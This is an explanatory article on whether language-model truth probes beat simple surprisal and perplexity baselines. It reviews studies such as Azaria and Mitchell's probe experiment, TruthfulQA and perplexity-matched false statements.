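# Surprisal Baselines for Claims about What Language Models Know

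## What does it mean to say that a probe shows a model knows a statement is false?

Researchers who study what language models know train small classifiers, called probes, on the numbers a model computes internally while it processes a statement. Many of these probes sort true statements from false ones well above chance, and some researchers conclude that the model knows which statements are false. But a false statement is often also an unlikely piece of text, and a language model's basic training teaches it which text is likely. A surprisal baseline is a comparison score that measures how well one could sort the statements using only how unlikely the text is. If the probe does no better than this baseline, its accuracy is little evidence that the model knows which statements are false.

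### How a language model scores text

A language model takes a text as input and outputs a probability for each token (a word, piece of a word or punctuation mark) that could come next. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) uses the example "Mike Trout plays for the". From those five tokens, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and "Angels", the name of Trout's baseball team, should get a high one. The model makes the same kind of prediction at every earlier position, such as after "Mike" and after "Mike Trout". One can therefore score any text with a model, including text that a person wrote, by looking up the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next.

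Surprisal is the negative logarithm of that probability. With natural logarithms, a token with probability 1 has a surprisal of 0, a token with probability 0.5 has 0.69, and a token with probability 0.01 has 4.6. For a whole text $x$ of $N$ tokens one adds up the values, as *Hey, guess what* (2026), a study of typicality inferences in language models, does:

$$S(x) = -\sum_{k=1}^{N} \log p(t_k \mid t_{<k})$$

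Here $t_k$ is the token at position $k$ and $t_{<k}$ stands for all the tokens before it. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying the probabilities, and no token can bring the sum down. Long sentences therefore tend to score as more surprising than short ones, whatever they are about. Perplexity corrects for this by averaging over tokens before undoing the logarithm:

$$PP(x) = \exp\left(\frac{S(x)}{N}\right)$$

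A text of four tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.01 has a surprisal of about 7.4 nats. Its perplexity is about 6.3, which is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among six equally likely tokens at every step. The least likely token accounts for well over half of the surprisal.

These quantities carry a good deal of factual information. After "The capital of France is", a competent model gives "Paris" a higher probability than "Tokyo". *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) uses this example and attributes the difference to the model having learned the fact, or at least having learned that "Paris" appears more often at the end of such sentences. Much of the dispute over truth probes is about the distinction between these two explanations.

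### Activations and probes

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has its own vector, a long list of numbers. These vectors are the model's activations, which many papers call hidden states. Each layer computes a token's new vector from its old one and the vectors of the tokens before it. In "The earth is round", therefore, only the vector at "round" can draw on the whole sentence. If the model computes whether the sentence is true, the last token is the natural place to look for the result.

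Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, gives the general recipe for looking. One runs labelled examples through a finished model, saves the activations from one layer, and trains a separate classifier to predict the labels from them. The model itself does not change. For truth, the labels are 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. The simplest version is a linear probe:

$$\hat{p}(\text{true}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

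Here $h$ is the activation vector, $w$ is a list of weights of the same length, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to bring the outputs as close as possible to the labels. The weights $w$ define a direction in activation space, and if true statements cluster towards one end of it and false ones towards the other, researchers call it a truth direction. They then test the probe on statements that were not in its training data.

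Probes are commonly scored by accuracy or AUC. Accuracy is the share of test statements that the probe puts on the right side of a cutoff, usually 0.5. When half the statements are true, guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5. AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing also gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC doesn't depend on a cutoff, so a probe whose scores all run too high can have a good AUC but poor accuracy.

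### The experiment behind the claim

The best-known statement of the claim is the title of Azaria and Mitchell's 2023 paper, *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. They reasoned that to predict what follows a sentence well, a model must hold some internal record of whether the sentence was true, and that a classifier should be able to extract this record. For example, a likely continuation of "The sun orbits the Earth" is that people used to believe this, whereas text following "The Earth orbits the sun" more probably moves on to other planets.

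Azaria and Mitchell built a dataset of 6,084 short sentences, about half of them true, on six topics: cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For the first five topics, they filled sentence templates from tables. One true sentence was "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1". To make a false version, they took the value from another randomly chosen row, which gave "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". ChatGPT generated the scientific facts and an opposite for each. Two people checked them, and Azaria and Mitchell dropped 48 that either person questioned.

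Azaria and Mitchell ran each sentence through two language models from Meta, OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b, both small by present standards. Each model has 32 layers, and each layer represents a token with 4,096 numbers. The probe was a neural network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, which made it a little more flexible than a linear probe. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, rotating through all six, so that it could not learn in training what true sentences about the test topic look like. They trained each probe three times and averaged the results.

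Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, repeated the experiment with the original data and code, training 20 probes per layer. The averages over the six topics barely moved:

| Layer | Llama 2-7b, original | Llama 2-7b, reproduced | OPT-6.7b, original | OPT-6.7b, reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.830 | 0.828 | 0.652 | 0.658 |
| 20 | 0.806 | 0.801 | 0.710 | 0.711 |
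| 24 | 0.762 | 0.759 | 0.689 | 0.693 |
| 28 | 0.732 | 0.735 | 0.651 | 0.662 |
| 32 (last) | 0.711 | 0.733 | 0.645 | 0.644 |

The results are reliable, and in both models probes are more accurate on the middle layers than on the last one. But the averages combine topics with very different accuracies. At layer 16 of Llama 2-7b, the original accuracy was 0.92 on cities and 0.69 on chemical elements. Azaria and Mitchell guessed that the training data contained more about cities than about elements.

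They compared the probe with three kinds of baseline. The first was the same classifier trained on the activations of BERT, an older and smaller language model, and it averaged 0.54. For the second, they showed OPT-6.7b three or five labelled statements from the test topic, followed by the statement in question, and compared the probabilities of "true" and "false" as the next word. This also scored 0.54. For the third, they measured how probable OPT-6.7b made a statement after "It is true that" and after "It is false that", and picked the higher. This scored 0.56. They ran the prompting baselines only on OPT-6.7b, so there is no prompting result to compare with the headline 0.83 for Llama 2-7b.

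They also checked whether the classifier was merely memorising. Trained on the real labels at layer 20 of OPT-6.7b, it fitted 86.4% of its training data, compared with 62.5% when the labels were randomly shuffled. They read the gap as evidence of real structure in the activations, which seems fair, though the 62.5% means the classifier could memorise some of the data.

The results were weaker on 245 factual sentences that OPT-6.7b had generated. With the last layer, accuracy was 0.62 but AUC was 0.76, because the probes rated about 70% of the sentences as true when about half were. Azaria and Mitchell used 30% of the sentences to choose a better cutoff, about 0.87, and accuracy on the rest rose to 0.71. They said the pattern might be a sign that the probe calls any plausible-sounding sentence true.

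Later papers still use both their method and their vocabulary. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) uses their probe and finds that a linear version comes within 0.01 AUC of the neural network in all twelve comparisons. Orgad, Toker and colleagues' *LLMs Know More Than They Show* keeps the vocabulary and reports that activations hold far more information about truthfulness than earlier work had recognised.

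### The zebra problem

One of the false sentences in the dataset is "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". Servedio and colleagues cite it to illustrate the problem with creating falsehoods by random substitution. Hardly anyone would write this sentence, and a language model would hardly ever generate it. If a probe gives it a low score, we can't tell from the score alone whether the probe is responding to the sentence's falsehood or its strangeness.

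The second possibility requires no unusual mechanism in the model. The model already predicts the next token from the vector at "uses", and "flying" will rank low in that prediction. Later tokens can draw on the vectors at both words, so the activations at the end of the sentence could easily carry some trace of the mismatch. A probe trained on labels will use that trace if it helps predict them.

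Holding out a topic does not rule out the possibility that the probe detects improbability rather than falsehood. Random swaps produce improbable sentences in every topic, so a probe that learned to detect improbability on five topics would also detect it on the sixth. The baselines do not help much either. The BERT classifier tests whether a different model's activations would do as well. The "It is true that" test compares the same sentence after two prefixes, which Azaria and Mitchell chose because it cancels the effects of sentence length and word frequency. But it also cancels much of the improbability that the probe may be detecting. None of the baselines scores the 6,084 sentences by surprisal alone.

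The same worry applies to much higher scores. In the 2026 hallucination study, probes reach an AUC of at least 0.998 on a synthetic benchmark with items such as "The capital of France is" followed by "Paris" or "Berlin". The wrong answer in such a pair will nearly always also be the less probable one.

Truth is different from typicality, which is how much a text resembles what the model saw in training. Surprisal and perplexity are the usual measures of typicality. A statement can be true or false, and typical or atypical, which gives four cases. The last two columns of the table show how a probe should classify each example if it tracks truth and if it tracks typicality.

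| Case | Example | Probe tracks truth | Probe tracks typicality |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and typical | Kevin Durant is a basketball player | true | true |
| True and atypical | Jennifer Aniston is a female person | true | false |
| False and typical | The Earth is flat | false | true |
| False and atypical | The zebra uses flying for locomotion | false | false |

The two explanations make the same predictions for the Durant and zebra sentences, so a probe will have high accuracy under either explanation if the dataset is made up mostly of such sentences. Only true statements that are unusual as text and false statements that are familiar as text can distinguish the explanations.

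All the examples except the zebra come from Azaria and Mitchell's list of 17 sentences outside the dataset, which compares each sentence's probability under OPT-6.7b with the probe's score. They made the list to answer the suggestion that a sentence's probability could be used to tell whether it is true. "Jennifer Aniston is a female person" is true, but few people would bother to write it, and OPT-6.7b gives it a probability of about $3 \times 10^{-14}$. The false "Jennifer Aniston is not an actress", also six words long, is about 400 times as probable. The probe classifies both correctly, with scores of 0.64 and 0.08. It gives "The Earth is flat" a score of 0.03, even though the sentence must occur many times in the training data. With a cutoff of 0.5, it misclassifies one of the 17 sentences.

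This counts against the simplest rival explanation, that the probe tracks only a sentence's total probability. But 17 sentences are a small sample, and the scores are also consistent with a probe that responds to both truth and typicality. Three of the subjects (Durant, Aniston and Harry Potter) have more than one true sentence, and for each of them the most probable true sentence also has the highest score. "Jennifer Aniston is an actress" gets 0.9985, while the odder wording gets 0.64. The probe's one outright error is a score of 0.05 for "Kevin Durant is a basketeer", which Azaria and Mitchell count as true but which contains a very rare word.

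A better test needs many examples of the two middle cases, true statements that are improbable and false statements that are probable. Research on grammar has the same problem, since grammatical sentences are on average more probable than ungrammatical ones. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) addresses it by fitting probes on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. A probe that relied on probability alone should then do no better than chance on new sentences. For truth, Servedio and colleagues rebuilt the false statements so that their perplexity was close to that of the true ones.

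### Three claims in one word

Even if a probe classifies the odd truths and the familiar falsehoods well, it would still be unclear what the model "knows", because the word can refer to any of three claims of increasing strength.

The weakest claim is that truth is decodable, meaning that some classifier can predict from the activations whether a new statement is true. This is a claim about what information the activations contain, and probe accuracy is the right kind of evidence for it, provided that surprisal and other proxies for truth cannot explain the score. Even then, the score can mislead. *Not One Belief* (2026) cautions that a probe can learn the task itself instead of revealing what the activations encode.

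A stronger claim is that the model represents truth. Machine learning researchers often use "representation" to mean just activations, and in that sense the claim is empty. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, uses the word as philosophers of cognitive science do, with three criteria. The activations must carry information about the property. The system must use that information to perform its task. And it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property, since otherwise they could not help explain the system's mistakes. A probe tests only the first criterion. As Belinkov points out, researchers train the model and the probe separately, and a good probe score does not show whether the model's own predictions depend on the information the probe found.

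Levinstein and Herrmann use an analogy to explain the gap. A forecaster predicts stock prices very accurately by reversing every prediction made by an uncle who is reliably wrong. All the information in the forecasts comes from the uncle, but they are the opposite of what he thinks, and he buys his own stocks on his own bad judgement. A probe is like the forecaster, and the model is like the uncle. The probe is rewarded in training for matching the labels, using whatever recombination of the model's activations achieves that, but the model has never been rewarded for the probe's outputs.

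The strongest claim is that the model believes or knows that the statement is false. Belief seems to require more than one usable signal, though what else it requires is disputed. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose conditions that a representation must meet to count as belief-like. Knowledge requires still more, since one can believe a statement is false and be mistaken, or be right by luck. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, are wary of the everyday word "knowledge" and call the information that models retain from training "internal probabilistic knowledge".

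Azaria and Mitchell mostly put "knows" and "believes" in quotation marks, but their title has none. It also adds "lying", which fits the main experiment badly because the 6,084 sentences came from tables and from ChatGPT, and the two models only read them. The experiment measured whether a probe could decode a sentence's truth from the models' activations. They did not intervene on the activations to test whether either model used what the probe had found, so even an accuracy of 1.0 would have left the claims about representation and belief open.

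## How far does the probability of a text separate true statements from false ones?

Azaria and Mitchell did not score their full dataset by surprisal alone, so their results lack the most obvious comparison. Surprisal requires no training and can be computed from the token probabilities that the model already outputs. But there are several ways to combine those probabilities into one score per statement, and the choice can change which of two statements is rated more probable.

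### Five surprisal scores

Each statement $x$ consists of a question part $q$, such as "The capital of Australia is", and an answer $a$, such as "Canberra". A lower value on any of the five scores below counts as evidence that the statement is true.

| Score | Formula |
|---|---|
| Total surprisal | $S(x) = -\sum_{k=1}^{N} \log p(t_k \mid t_{<k})$ |
| Mean surprisal | $S(x)/N$ |
| Maximum surprisal | $\max_k \left[-\log p(t_k \mid t_{<k})\right]$ |
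| Answer surprisal | $-\log P(a \mid q)$ |
| Prior-corrected surprisal | $-\log P(a \mid q) + \log P(a \mid q_0)$ |

Total surprisal is the negative of the total log-probability. Mean surprisal ranks statements in the same order as perplexity, and maximum surprisal depends only on the least likely token. Answer surprisal sums the surprisal of only the answer's tokens. The prior-corrected score subtracts the answer's surprisal after $q_0$, a short stub without the question's content.

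In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) proposed the correction for multiple-choice tests. One of their questions asks what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use, and the options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A model may give much of its probability to "bathtub", which is a good answer but not an option. That leaves little for "whirlpool bath", so a worse option can score higher. Dividing each answer's probability after the question by its probability after a stub such as "the answer is:" compensates for the rarity of the phrase. They use a stub because their estimates of an answer's probability with no context "vary wildly". The stub is therefore part of the baseline, and a paper that uses the score should report it.

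According to *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), this kind of competition can change the result only if the probability on unlisted strings exceeds the gap between the top two options. If those options have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, and all unlisted strings together have 0.2, the leading option would stay ahead even if the runner-up received all the unlisted probability.

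The following example uses invented numbers. The five words of "The capital of Australia is" have surprisals of 3.0, 6.0, 0.5, 4.5 and 1.0 nats, which add up to 15.0. After these words, the two tokens of "Canberra" have surprisals of 1.6 ("Can") and 0.1 ("berra"), and "Sydney", which is one token, has a surprisal of 1.4. After the stub "The answer is", "Canberra" has a surprisal of 9.2 and "Sydney" has 6.2.

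| Score | Canberra (true) | Sydney (false) | Ranked as more likely true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 16.7 | 16.4 | Sydney |
| Mean | 2.39 | 2.73 | Canberra |
| Maximum | 6.0 | 6.0 | tie |
| Answer | 1.7 | 1.4 | Sydney |
| Prior-corrected | −7.5 | −4.8 | Canberra |

The mean gives the right result for a bad reason, because "berra" is nearly certain after "Can" and pulls the average down. The maximum comes from "capital", which both statements contain. The prior correction's ranking has a better basis. Asking about Australia's capital makes "Canberra" about 1,800 times as probable as it was after the stub, but "Sydney" only about 120 times as probable.

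### What length and rare words do to the scores

Total surprisal tends to rise with length. Averaging over tokens removes this effect, but padding a statement with predictable tokens lowers its mean. The maximum also tends to rise with length, since a longer sentence has more chances to include an unlikely word. Answer surprisal depends on the length of the answer but not the length of the question. The prior correction removes much of the remaining length effect because the same answer tokens appear in both of its terms.

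A rare name anywhere in a statement raises its total and mean surprisal, and the maximum may just be the surprisal of that name. A true statement about an obscure chemist can therefore have higher surprisal than a false one about Einstein. Answer surprisal avoids most of this problem if the rare name is in the question, but not if it is the answer. Prior correction helps with rare answers if the stub gives a sensible estimate of how rare they are.

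Tokenization also distorts word probabilities. The token for "John" can also begin "Johnson" or "Johnathan", so its probability overstates that of the word "John". Shi, Hauer and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in *Word Surprisal Correlates with Sentential Contradiction in LLMs* and developed an algorithm that corrects for it.

Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022), in *Event knowledge in large language models*, compared plausible sentences such as "The teacher bought the laptop" with implausible versions made by swapping the two nouns. For pairs with a person and an object, like this one, people's plausibility ratings of the two versions had a correlation of −0.29. The correlations for five language models' total log-probabilities were all positive, ranging from 0.57 to 0.95 across the sentence types tested. A model's score for a sentence thus depended more on which words were in it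 than on whether the event made sense.

Kauf and colleagues also replaced the words in their sentences with near-synonyms, as in "The instructor purchased the computer". People's ratings of the original and reworded sentences correlated at 0.90, but the models' scores correlated at only 0.27 to 0.56. Three of the five models ranked "The fedora adorned the milliner" above "The milliner adorned the fedora". Kauf and colleagues suggest that rare words such as "milliner" explain some of these errors.

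### How well the scores do

Lee, Bang and colleagues (2020), in *Misinformation Has High Perplexity*, proposed perplexity as a measure of falseness three years before Azaria and Mitchell's paper. They further trained a small version of GPT-2 on evidence sentences retrieved for a set of COVID-19 claims, then classified a claim as false if its perplexity exceeded a cutoff. Among their examples, "The main way the COVID-19 spreads is through respiratory droplets" had a perplexity of 5.8, and a false claim about catching the disease from overseas parcels had a perplexity of 556.2.

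The method correctly classified 75.4% of 142 scientific claims and 74.4% of 340 political ones. Most of the claims were false, so calling every claim false would have scored 71.1% and 77.4%, about four points worse on the scientific claims and three points better on the political ones. The extra training also makes the results harder to interpret, because a claim worded like the evidence gets a low perplexity partly because of its wording.

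Kauf and colleagues' test is cleaner because it compares a plausible sentence with a version that swaps its nouns, which removes most effects of length and word frequency. When the swapped version was impossible ("The laptop bought the teacher"), the five models gave the plausible version a higher probability in 96% of pairs on average. When it was merely unlikely ("The boy tutored the nanny"), they did so in 78%, compared with 95% for people. Most factual errors resemble the unlikely case, since a sentence that names the wrong city as a country's capital still describes something possible.

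These models date from 2018 to 2023, but log-probability remains a serious baseline. In *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, Kauf (2024) found log-probability more reliable than asking a model directly, even for instruction-tuned models. But activations contain some information that log-probability misses. In *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025), directions in activation space were better than probabilities at predicting how people sort events into categories such as possible and impossible.

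Shi and colleagues tested surprisal on contradictions between two sentences. They put each pair into the frame "Since A, therefore B" and averaged the surprisal of the content words in B. For facts about capitals, languages and software, AUC was between 0.98 and 1.00 in all four models, each with 3 to 4 billion parameters. But the frame states the true fact first, so when A gives Valletta as the capital of Malta, the model only has to detect that B names another city.

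The results were much weaker where the pairs were less uniform. AUC was 0.67 to 0.70 on sentence pairs written by people and 0.56 to 0.87 on simple stories about who is in which room. Negation was a particular problem. After "John is not in the kitchen", one Llama model still assigned a low surprisal to "kitchen" in "John is in the kitchen", presumably because the word had just appeared.

*Truth in Contrast* (Srey, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) provides the figures closest to the missing baseline for single statements with no premise. Its data cover six topics in eight languages, with about 6,085 statements per language, almost exactly the size of Azaria and Mitchell's dataset. Perplexity reached an AUC of 0.72 in English and averaged 0.64 over the eight languages, with a low of 0.56 in Hindi. The choice of score mattered a great deal, with English AUCs ranging from 0.55 to 0.73 across six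 scores based on the model's predictive distribution.

Srey and colleagues did better with a contrastive score, the difference between a statement's probability after a description of factual statements and its probability after a description of non-factual ones. This score reached 0.78 in English and 0.69 on average. Because both terms use the same statement, much of the effect of its typicality cancels out, so the method is closer to prompting the model for a true-or-false label than to measuring surprisal.

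Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Transferable and Efficient Non-Factual Content Detection via Probe Training*, scored 1,000 statements from the Azaria and Mitchell benchmark with Llama 2-7b. Maximum surprisal had an AUC of 0.61, while a probe of Azaria and Mitchell's design, trained on 5,000 other statements from the benchmark, reached 0.90. Choosing a weak surprisal score as the baseline can make a probe look better. The probe's advantage here is 0.29 over maximum surprisal, but it would be 0.18 over a perplexity AUC of 0.72, which comes from a different experiment.

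Maximum surprisal did even worse on answers that Llama 2-7b had generated itself, with an AUC between 0.54 and 0.58 on three sets of questions. This is expected, because a model tends to generate text to which it assigns high probability, whether the answer is right or wrong. Perplexity is still a standard comparison for such answers, and *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for hallucination detectors, includes it.

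### Familiar falsehoods and obscure truths

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) is a benchmark of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception or superstition. It targets imitative falsehoods, which are false answers with a high likelihood on the model's training distribution. For example, when asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack, GPT-3 answered that it can help.

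A model that predicts text more accurately should reproduce more of these falsehoods, and this is roughly what Lin and colleagues found. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues also ran a multiple-choice version in which they ranked the reference answers by likelihood, and no model did significantly better than random guessing.

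These models are old, and the questions are not a random sample of human knowledge. Lin and colleagues kept 437 questions after discarding those that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, then used what they had learned to write another 380. The benchmark therefore can't be used to estimate how common familiar falsehoods are, but it contains hundreds of cases in which a surprisal score and a truth detector should give opposite results.

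Obscure truths produce the opposite error. Language models learn what people are likely to write, which Holtzman and colleagues distinguish from what is plausible or possible. Goel (2023), in *On the Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models*, gives the example of the Dutch city in which the government has its headquarters. The answer is The Hague, but Amsterdam is bigger and a more likely guess if one leaves out the word "government". Goel's remedy is to choose the response $r$ with the highest ratio

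$$\tau(r,q) = \frac{P(r \mid q)}{P(r \mid \text{“?”})}$$

This is the same prior correction, but with a question mark as the stub and no logarithm. Its motivation comes from methods that reward members of a crowd whose answers are more common than predicted, and it aims to avoid popular misconceptions rather than compensate for synonyms.

On TruthfulQA, the ratio raised the accuracy of LLaMA-2 7B from 0.34 to 0.58. It corrected 313 answers and made 120 correct answers wrong. But averaging the log-probability over tokens already raised accuracy to 0.54, so most of the improvement could have come from removing the effect of length. In the older GPT-2 models, averaging made little difference, but the ratio added 9 to 16 points.

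Results on TruthfulQA also call for caution because the benchmark was designed around common wrong answers, so unusual answers are more often right. Goel noticed that accuracy could rise further if the method favored the answer with the lowest prior more heavily, even to the point where the question hardly mattered. Goel rejected that extreme version because it exploits the benchmark's design, and checked the ratio on two tests of common-sense reasoning, where it mostly helped or made no difference.

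Within TruthfulQA, the ratio did very poorly on some categories. For LLaMA-2 7B, accuracy fell from 0.75 to 0.08 on questions about misinformation, where the reference answer is often "I have no comment", a stock phrase that fits any question. It fell from 0.86 to 0.29 on logical falsehoods such as "Are all real numbers real numbers?" Holtzman and colleagues also had mixed results. Compared with the uncorrected answer probability, their correction raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 33% to 58% on one set of science questions and lowered it from 74% to 63% on another. No single surprisal score is the strongest baseline in every case, so a fair comparison has to include several.

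### Why probability follows truth at all

The simplest reason a model may assign true statements higher probability than false ones is frequency, since a model that matches its training text will favour the truth where most of that text states it. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested whether models still favour true answers when true and false answers are equally frequent.

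Krestnikov generated 5,000 mathematical problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, with step-by-step solutions. Each problem appeared twice in the training text, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in one version of the corpus, while in the other every wrong solution to a given type of problem followed the same false rule. Krestnikov then trained small transformers from scratch on each corpus.

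The usual test checks whether the model gives the correct solution a higher probability than one wrong solution. Krestnikov shows that this test is biased. Suppose a model has no preference and puts half its probability on the correct answer and half on errors. If the errors can take ten forms, each gets 0.05, and the correct answer wins every comparison with 0.5. To remove the bias, Krestnikov added up the probability of every error that the generator could have produced:

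$$\text{correct share} = \frac{c}{c + e_1 + e_2 + \dots + e_n}$$

Here $c$ is the probability of the correct solution, and $e_1$ to $e_n$ are the probabilities of the $n$ possible errors. A model that only reproduces the training frequencies has a share of exactly 50%.

| Model size (parameters) | Random errors: correct solution beats one error | Random errors: correct share | One false rule: correct share |
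|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

When the errors were random, only the largest of these models showed a preference for the correct solution, and it was much smaller than the pairwise test suggested. The low shares in the smaller models are partly an artefact, because weak models spread some probability over strings that were not in their training data. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, no model of any size showed a preference for the correct solution. The shares were slightly below 50% mainly because the false solutions were a little shorter. With solutions of equal length, the shares rose to between 46.7% and 49.3%.

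When the false rule was more frequent than the truth, the models usually ranked the false solution higher. They did so in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions were false, and in 90% when 80% were false.

The original explanation, reflected in the title, was that training favours whatever compresses the data best, and that random errors are hard to compress. Krestnikov has since withdrawn the evidence for this explanation. In one experiment, going from one false rule to two raised pairwise accuracy from 47% to 79% but left the share at 48%. The gain came entirely from splitting the probability of a false answer between two answers.

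The share did depend on whether the model could predict which error would occur. Krestnikov trained models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters on corpora in which the error was either random or determined by a digit in the problem. The correct share was 54% to 57% with random errors and 43% to 45% with predictable ones. Krestnikov cautions that the lower share could reflect less confidence in the correct answer instead of a shift towards the false system. In one unexplained exception, the correct solution kept a 56% share against a different single false rule in the 86-million-parameter model.

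If the result carries over from arithmetic to ordinary text, it would fit the pattern in the benchmarks. Popular myths are consistent errors, repeated by many people in the same form, so training does little to lower their probability. Azaria and Mitchell's random substitutions are scattered errors, and the splitting problem applies to them too. If a model gives the correct atomic number of hydrogen a probability of 0.3 and spreads 0.7 evenly over a hundred wrong numbers, each wrong number gets only 0.007. The true sentence is then more probable than any particular false one, even though most of the probability is on falsehoods.

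Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose that a model trained only to predict text develops a truth direction because false statements tend to occur near other false statements. After a claim that the moon landing was a hoax, the claim that the Earth is flat is more likely, so keeping track of truth improves prediction. In 2,913 news articles, they found that two events from the same article were both labelled certainly false about twice as often as chance would predict. This support is indirect, because the labels mark events presented as not having happened, rather than false claims in the article.

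Ravfogel and colleagues then built an artificial language in which the hypothesis holds by design. Each training text has four tokens: a subject, its attribute, another subject and its attribute, as in "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". In 99% of the texts both attributes are correct, and in the rest both are random. They trained a one-layer transformer on texts with 512 subjects and 512 attributes. During training, they repeatedly fitted linear probes to predict whether a text was true, using equal numbers of true and false texts.

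The model memorised the facts within the first 1,000 batches of training. It then predicted the correct attribute for the later subject with near certainty, even when the earlier attribute was wrong. A truth direction emerged abruptly after about 7,500 batches. At roughly the same time, the model became less confident in the correct attribute when the earlier one was wrong, which improved its predictions on false texts. When 99.9% of the texts were true, the direction appeared later, and when all of them were true, it did not appear.

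The model computes whether a statement is true by comparing the attribute it predicts for a subject with the one in the text. After the attribute appears, the model's activations combine the two, which largely cancel if they match and leave a shorter vector than if they differ. The layer then rescales all vectors to a common length, which turns the difference in length into a difference that a linear probe can detect. Before this rescaling, Ravfogel and colleagues' probes did no better than guessing.

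The same two phases appeared in small transformers trained on English sentences paired by truth value. The researchers don't expect a full-sized model to use exactly this mechanism, but they found the predicted sensitivity to context in Llama 3-8B. Placing two false sentences before a statement, instead of two true ones, lowered the probability of the correct final word by a factor of 4.55.

In the artificial language, the true attribute of a subject is the one that usually follows it in the training text. The model detects a false statement by the mismatch between the attribute it predicted and the one in the text, so a probe for truth and a probe for typicality would give the same answers on every text in that language.

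## Do truth probes still work when probability no longer tracks truth?

In ordinary language, unlike in the artificial language of Ravfogel and colleagues, researchers can choose statements so that the true ones are not the more typical ones. They can select false statements that are as probable as the true ones, add a "not" so that the false version becomes more probable than the true one, or state facts in wording the model has rarely seen.

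### False statements with matched perplexity

Servedio and colleagues kept Azaria and Mitchell's tables and sentence templates but used the tested model's own perplexity to choose the false values. For each true statement, the procedure has five steps:

1. Put every other value of the property into the template. For "Lyon is a city in France", this gives one false candidate for each other country in the dataset.
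2. Compute the perplexity of every candidate under the model being tested.
3. Discard the fact unless the true sentence is among the 10% of candidates with the lowest perplexity.
4. Keep only the false candidates whose perplexity is less than 1.1 times that of the true sentence.
5. Give each remaining candidate a sampling probability, narrow the list to the most probable ones, and draw one.

The sampling probability in the last step is

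$$P(c) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{PP(c) - PP_{\min}}{PP_{\max} - PP_{\min}}\right)$$

where $PP_{\min}$ and $PP_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest perplexities among all the candidates, including the true one. The narrowing keeps at most ten candidates, then the smallest group of these whose probabilities add up to 0.9.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Lyon is a city in France" has a perplexity of 20 and that the versions with Belgium, Switzerland and Germany have 18, 21 and 23. With 60 countries, the true sentence must have one of the six lowest perplexities, and it has the second lowest. The perplexity limit for false candidates is 22, which keeps Belgium and Switzerland and excludes Germany. If the least plausible country has a perplexity of 118, Belgium gets a probability of 0.51 and Switzerland 0.49. The formula gives the more plausible falsehood only a slightly higher probability,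 so nearly all of the matching comes from the limit in step 4.

That limit still allows sizable differences in total probability, because perplexity is an average over tokens. For a ten-token sentence, a factor of 1.1 in perplexity is a factor of $1.1^{10}$, or about 2.6, in total probability. But Servedio and colleagues found that the false statements often had lower perplexity than the true ones. On such data, a probe that tracked only perplexity should have an accuracy of about 0.5 or less.

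They trained Azaria and Mitchell's probe on either the original or the matched statements and tested it on the matched ones. The table gives the accuracies for layer 16 of Llama 2-7b, alongside the reproduced results on the original data. It leaves out the scientific facts, which have no matched version because they did not come from tables.

| Topic | Matched sentences | Original training and test data | Original training, matched test | Matched training and test data |
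|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 674 | 0.917 | 0.894 | 0.930 |
| Inventions | 336 | 0.885 | 0.789 | 0.796 |
| Elements | 118 | 0.701 | 0.680 | 0.662 |
| Animals | 116 | 0.788 | 0.584 | 0.632 |
| Companies | 326 | 0.867 | 0.777 | 0.827 |
| Average | | 0.832 | 0.745 | 0.769 |

Accuracy stays far above 0.5, which is good evidence that the activations contain information about truth that perplexity misses. The accuracy of the probe trained on the original data falls by 0.09 on average, about a quarter of its lead over guessing. The missing zebra sentences may not explain all of this loss, because the matched falsehoods are also harder in another way. Belgium is a better wrong guess for Lyon than Mongolia is, so a model that was unsure where Lyon is might separate France from Belgium less clearly even if its activations tracked only truth.

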